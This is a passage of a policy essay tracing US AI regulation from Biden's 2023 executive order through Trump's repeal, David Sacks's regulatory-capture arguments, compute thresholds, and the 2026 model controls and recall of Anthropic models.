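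Safety advocates may have had more influence than any company on section 4.2. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, a think tank with long ties to the Defense Department, had played a key role in the order, including its reporting requirements. RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices and federal agencies.

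This is influence by a wealthy private network, and it deserves scrutiny, but it differs from capture by firms. The advocates wanted the government to watch the biggest laboratories because they feared what those laboratories might build. But the network also had ties to the laboratories. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. When Biden signed the order, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was also a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, a position he held until December 2023. None of these ties proves that anyone drafted a rule to help a company, but they explain why critics found it hard to tell the safety movement from the industry.

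A few weeks after the order, Ng described a wider set of motives in *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI, Actors Reach Accord on AI* (2023), an issue of his newsletter. He repeated that some companies exaggerated the dangers of AI to avoid competing with open-source software, but added that an American faction wanted to keep open models from the country's adversaries for military and economic reasons. The senior officials he spoke to mostly dismissed the idea of human extinction and worried about disinformation instead. If he was right, Thompson's extinction statement had less effect on the drafters than Thompson believed.

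Academic research on capture in AI policy is still thin. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information that officials need. These numbers reflect what a small group of specialists had noticed, not how often influence succeeded, and the study did not test whether firms had captured Biden's order. The specialists mainly worried that capture would produce weak rules, distorted priorities or no rules at all. Sacks instead feared that incumbents would secure burdensome rules to crush their rivals.

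### Which developers had to report

CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in mid-November that no existing system was thought to have reached the order's main threshold of 10^26 operations. The duty also covered planned training, so the leading laboratories could fall under it before finishing a model of that size.

The cost of such a model helps to show why the early burden was small. An H100, the best widely sold AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, a training run at the threshold would need:

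10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At $2 for each chip-hour, the computation alone would cost about $140 million. Spending $1 million on lawyers and paperwork would raise the developer's bill by 0.7 per cent. Jack, of the image-generation company Midjourney, likewise said that week that "a single report is nothing" to anyone spending $50 million on a training run.

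The calculation also illustrates Ng's concern. According to JD Supra, the computing power a dollar buys rises tenfold every few years. After one such rise, the same run would cost $14 million. After two, it would cost $1.4 million, and the $1 million of paperwork would add about 70 per cent to that. A threshold that covers only the largest companies in 2023 could reach ordinary start-ups within a decade, unless officials raised it or made the reports cheaper.

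The threshold had not reached ordinary start-ups by the time Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computation behind AI models, estimated that training Grok 3 took more than 10^26 operations, making it one of the first released models known to be that large. Elon Musk's company xAI, then less than two years old, released it in February 2025 but had done much of the training while the order was in force. The rule would therefore have applied to a new entrant almost as soon as it applied to anyone, although this entrant had raised billions of dollars and built one of the largest computing clusters in the world.

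The number of models above the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was certain to grow. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that between 45 and 148 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. Several may come from the same company, so the number of developers would be smaller.

### What happened to open models and start-ups

The order's defenders could point out that the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended in July 2024 against restricting models with widely available weights for the time being. Biden had asked the department to consider regulatory options for these models, which was Sacks's best reason to expect restrictions. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks, compare open models with closed ones and prepare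 to act if the dangers grew.

This outcome contradicts the prediction that open-source software would be an early target, though it left future restrictions possible. Open models were also approaching the reporting threshold much faster than the comparison with Llama 2 had suggested. A week before the department published its recommendations, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and had learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

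6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That was about 45 times the computation used to train Llama 2, released a year earlier, and 38 per cent of the threshold. The next open model of this kind might have exceeded the threshold, but Meta could easily have afforded the reports.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule. Companies would have to notify the department every quarter if they were training a model above 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months, and then answer its questions about testing and security. The proposal kept the existing model threshold but narrowed the definition of a reportable cluster by raising the required networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report. It had not completed the rule when Trump revoked the order,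 so the rule never took effect.

The proposal partly supports each side. Officials were turning an interim duty into a regular one with quarterly deadlines, as the critics had expected, but they had not lowered the thresholds or added a power to block a model's release. Fifteen months is too short to tell whether they would have done so later.

California legislators proposed stricter rules in SB 1047, a bill that used compute thresholds like the order's. According to the law firm Covington & Burling, it would have required developers of large models to meet testing, reporting and security duties. Critics had predicted that regulation would grow this way, but through federal agencies rather than state legislators. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although incumbents seeking regulation to keep out competitors would have had good reason to support it. Andreessen Horowitz also opposed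 it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The order's direct effects on start-ups were modest and mixed. *What's in the AI executive order*, by the start-up advocacy group Engine, called it "a mixed bag" whose results would depend on the agencies. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz thought reporting would make new technology slower and more expensive to develop, but he was describing a future burden for most of the companies he spoke for.

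Biden's order encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to protect competition. Reid Hoffman, an investor who sat on Microsoft's board and had backed OpenAI, told an audience in November 2023 that he was "a 95%-98% supporter" of the order. Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* reports that he endorsed the reporting duties and red-team testing but did not want the commission watching the AI industry for anti-competitive conduct. He said start-ups were not being impeded. Hoffman, who had close ties to the incumbents, supported the rules that Sacks thought would benefit them and objected to the part of the order that might have helped their competitors.

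## From the broadcast to the repeal and the new federal controls of 2026

On 2 December 2023, a month after the broadcast, Donald Trump told a campaign rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. He also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican Party put the pledge to cancel the order in its July 2024 platform, saying the "dangerous" order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

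Sacks was not yet a Trump supporter when Trump made the pledge. In May 2023 he had helped host the online launch of Ron DeSantis's rival campaign. On 6 June 2024 he and Palihapitiya hosted a fundraiser for Trump at Sacks's home in San Francisco, and two weeks later Trump appeared on All-In. Goldman (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* that Sacks said he had never expected to go into government until that appearance.

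Trump named Sacks White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency on 5 December 2024. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) explained that Sacks would be a special government employee, limited to 130 days of work a year. He did not have to sell his investments or disclose them publicly, but he had to stay out of matters that conflicted with them.

### The reasons for repeal

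Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. Friedberg had been right that a successor could do this quickly and easily. Trump used Executive Order 14148, which cancelled 78 Biden orders and memoranda together and gave no reason specific to AI.

Trump gave his reasons for the repeal three days later in Executive Order 14179. His stated aims were to remove "barriers to American AI innovation" and to have AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). That December, in Executive Order 14365, he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" (Federal Register, 2025).

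| The hosts' argument in 2023 | Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Executive Order 14365, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules would slow American companies and help rivals abroad | Main reason | Main reason |
| Large companies were using regulation to keep out newcomers | Absent | Absent, though Trump says start-ups suffer most from conflicting rules |
| Officials should regulate uses of AI, not methods of building it | Absent | Absent |
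| Too many regulators would write overlapping rules | Absent | Prominent, but about 50 states instead of federal agencies |
| Developers would have to account for diversity, equity and inclusion | Prominent, as "engineered social agendas" | Prominent, with a Colorado discrimination law as the example |
| It was too early to regulate | Absent | Brief: "the earliest days of this technological revolution" |

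The official case for repeal did not include regulatory capture, the hosts' main charge. Trump gave far more weight to ideology, which came up on the show only in a passing, mistaken remark about diversity rules. Both the hosts and Trump feared losing ground to other countries, but so did nearly every critic of the order.

There is little sign that the podcast caused the repeal. Trump promised the repeal six months before he went on the show, when Sacks was looking for a different candidate, and new presidents routinely cancel their predecessors' orders. Other people were also pressing for it. A Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI" in March 2024, and in July the Washington Post reported that Trump's allies were drafting a replacement order. The broadcast may have helped turn investors against Biden, but that would have added to Trump's support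 without shaping his policy.

Sacks's influence is much easier to show after the repeal. In Executive Order 14179, Trump made Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, jointly responsible for writing a national action plan within 180 days. He also made Sacks one of the three officials who would review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

### What survived

Under that review, agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind work that conflicted with the new policy, but could keep the rest. The duty to report large training runs ended, along with the permanent rule that the Commerce Department had proposed in 2024.

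Many of the government's internal AI programmes and posts continued. When the White House budget office rewrote its instructions on AI in April 2025, it kept the chief AI officers, whom Friedberg had mistaken for regulators of private software. The pilot programme that shares computing power with researchers also continued. The Commerce Department had announced its AI Safety Institute in the same week as Biden's order, and later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre was still operating in July 2026, when its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

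Government testing of private models also extended beyond the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not include some leading developers, and NIST did not have to publish its findings.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, uses Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier models.

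### Sacks in office

The administration launched its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 at a live podcast in Washington called "Winning the AI Race". All-In hosted it with Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. Goldman describes Sacks and his co-hosts going through a 28-page document that Sacks had produced with Sriram Krishnan, formerly of Andreessen Horowitz. It contained more than 90 recommendations, including looser federal and state rules, more data centres and easier exports of American technology to approved countries. Vice President JD Vance warned the audience against regulating "ourselves to death". Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, called the plan "an excellent blueprint".

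In 2023 Sacks had accused powerful people in technology of shaping policy for their own benefit. Now an investor had helped write the policy, and executives who stood to gain from it applauded on stage. Sacks had described capture that adds rules, but this plan removed them, so it looks more like the kind that worried most of the specialists whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed, in which industry influence produces weak rules. However, Trump had promised deregulation before he hired Sacks, and a president who wants lighter rules will naturally choose advisers who agree. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said the suggestion of a conflict of interest was false.

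On 14 October 2025 Sacks repeated his old charge, this time against Anthropic, which he accused of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, described his fear of where AI was heading. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, spared companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. The revenue limit is a good answer for California, because it removes most of the fixed costs on which the capture argument depends. It doesn't answer the complaint about state laws in general, since another state can set a lower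 limit or none.

Trump took up that complaint on 11 December 2025 in Executive Order 14365. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law himself, so Trump also asked Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a bill for Congress that would override state laws with a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

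The order directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), in consultation with Sacks, to begin deciding whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. This was odd given Sacks's 2023 warning about a software regulator modelled on the FCC. Such a standard could bring back a version of the reporting duty that Trump had abolished, but its purpose would be to displace stricter state laws.

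### The controls of June 2026

Sacks left the AI post on 26 March 2026 after reaching the limit on his days of service. Nandita Bose of Reuters wrote that he would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, where he could make recommendations on a wider range of subjects. The council cannot regulate. Sacks was therefore an outside adviser when the administration turned towards controlling AI models.

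The change followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model that was very good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to devise a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service explains that developers of "covered frontier models" would be asked to let the government examine a new system for 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Its analysts noted that some of the order's tasks resembled those in Biden's order. Three of the podcast's hosts had expected Biden's order to look medieval by then.

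Unlike Biden, Trump asked for the models themselves and not just reports on them, but he made participation voluntary. He also chose to measure what a model could do instead of the computation used to train it. This was closer to what Friedberg had wanted in 2023, though the controls still applied to models rather than to the people who misused them.

Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The United States had previously applied export controls to the chips that train AI models, but never to a model itself.

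Anthropic disputed the grounds in a statement quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company said that the risks were no different from those of models already on the market, and that "a narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, called the decision "baffling", because the same administration had relaxed controls on selling advanced chips to China.

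The legal basis was also weak. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. An essay for the Harvard Law Review argued that this theory fits chatbot access poorly. The department might have done better to put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden rule that was to add a category for model weights.

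The president who had repealed Biden's order later banned access by all foreign nationals, including the H-1B worker at Facebook whom one host had worried about in 2023.

The hosts' warning about foreign competition also gained some support. The day after the directive, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model any company could download and run regardless of borders. Z.ai must have built the model earlier, so the directive did not cause the release, but it did give Z.ai a way to market it.

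Anthropic restored access on 1 July. OpenAI had confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

### Voluntary testing or licensing?

Trump's order expressly created no licensing requirement, and Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created one without support from an existing statute or a new law. Yet critics from different political camps thought he had done so in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treated the events of June as proof of a charge that few others had made when Trump signed the order, that it was an involuntary preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress,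 a left-leaning think tank, called the system voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner (2026) used the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* and complained that the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, quotes two people familiar with the matter who said that officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official rejected this description, telling CNBC that the government did not approve releases.

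The official had a point legally, since no rule required a company to get permission. But a company that had watched the government remove a rival's product could hardly treat the review as optional. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping it would be risky, particularly if somebody raised a safety concern afterwards. For a developer with a finished model, this arrangement was more restrictive than Biden's order, under which a company had to file reports and could then release its model. In the summer of 2026, federal law did not require a company to report, but the government could stop or narrow a release without publishing its criteria.

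PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the vetting plans had left some in the industry longing for Biden-style regulation. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

The framework covered only closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities, and was most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. It exempted open-weight models from American companies. This differed from Sacks's 2023 prediction that the rules would favour the incumbents and make open-source software a main target. The exemption protects smaller developers, but it leaves a gap, because nobody can recall a dangerous open model once people have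 downloaded it.

### Sacks and the calls for regulation

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for government oversight of the most advanced AI and a slower pace of development. Altman agreed within hours. Sacks replied that laboratories worried about their own work should simply slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks wanted to rely on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products, instead of an approval regime for AI.

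Liability was consistent with the hosts' 2023 preference for punishing harm over controlling methods, and courts can apply it without a new agency. But it could damage open models, which Sacks had set out to protect. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani had listed both liability and licensing among the policies most harmful to open models. The effect would depend largely on whether courts treated a stranger's misuse of a model as a defect in the product.

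Sacks also became more dismissive of the warnings themselves. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). According to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026), Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the Anthropic researcher's resignation that set off the new demands for reform.

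Amodei published a more detailed plan on 30 November. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next. Under the plan, the government could block training or releases. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in the Axios article *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. He wrote that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses were building.

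Sacks's point about fixed costs is sound, and Amodei's plan went much further than the paperwork in Biden's order. A power to block training could protect the leading laboratories if officials used it mainly against newcomers. But the objection about small custom models applies only if the law covers them, and Amodei was writing about frontier models. A compulsory wait would also delay the leading laboratories. Anthropic had already postponed training its next model by six weeks, and it probably would not have accepted that expense just to make its lobbying look sincere.

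### Two forecasts

Sacks predicted in 2023 that overlapping rules would drive companies to "cry uncle" and beg for a single federal regulator. Companies did later call for federal rules. On the day of Amodei's plan, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. That same week, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

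Sacks was right that the industry would ask Washington for rules, but wrong about why and, so far, about the result. Biden's order had been gone for 22 months, so its overlapping rules could not have worn anyone down. Amodei and Altman said they feared losing control of the technology. The complaint about conflicting rules came from the White House, which wanted one national standard in place of 50 state ones and had given Sacks the job of helping to draft it. The industry's requests also did not produce a commission for all software. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found Trump and Congress in no hurry in September, and VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws by December.

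The other forecast was that if the government waited, the problems would become visible and the industry would have time to solve them. One problem did become visible during the wait, when Anthropic itself announced the hacking abilities of Mythos. Officials could then write a test for a known danger instead of relying on a count of operations. Anthropic and OpenAI also devised a sensible first response by giving their most capable cyber models to selected partners who could use them for defence.

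The hosts' plan relied on people in the industry for solutions, but the industry's own efforts did not settle the matter. On 29 September, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Two months later Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be released safely.

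Waiting also caused a problem that the hosts did not foresee. When officials decided in June 2026 that a model was dangerous, they had neither a law written for the purpose nor a published standard, so they used export controls and took the model away from every user to keep it from foreigners. Clear rules on when the government could stop a release, and how a company could appeal, might have prevented this. A reporting duty would not have, since NIST already had access to Anthropic's models.
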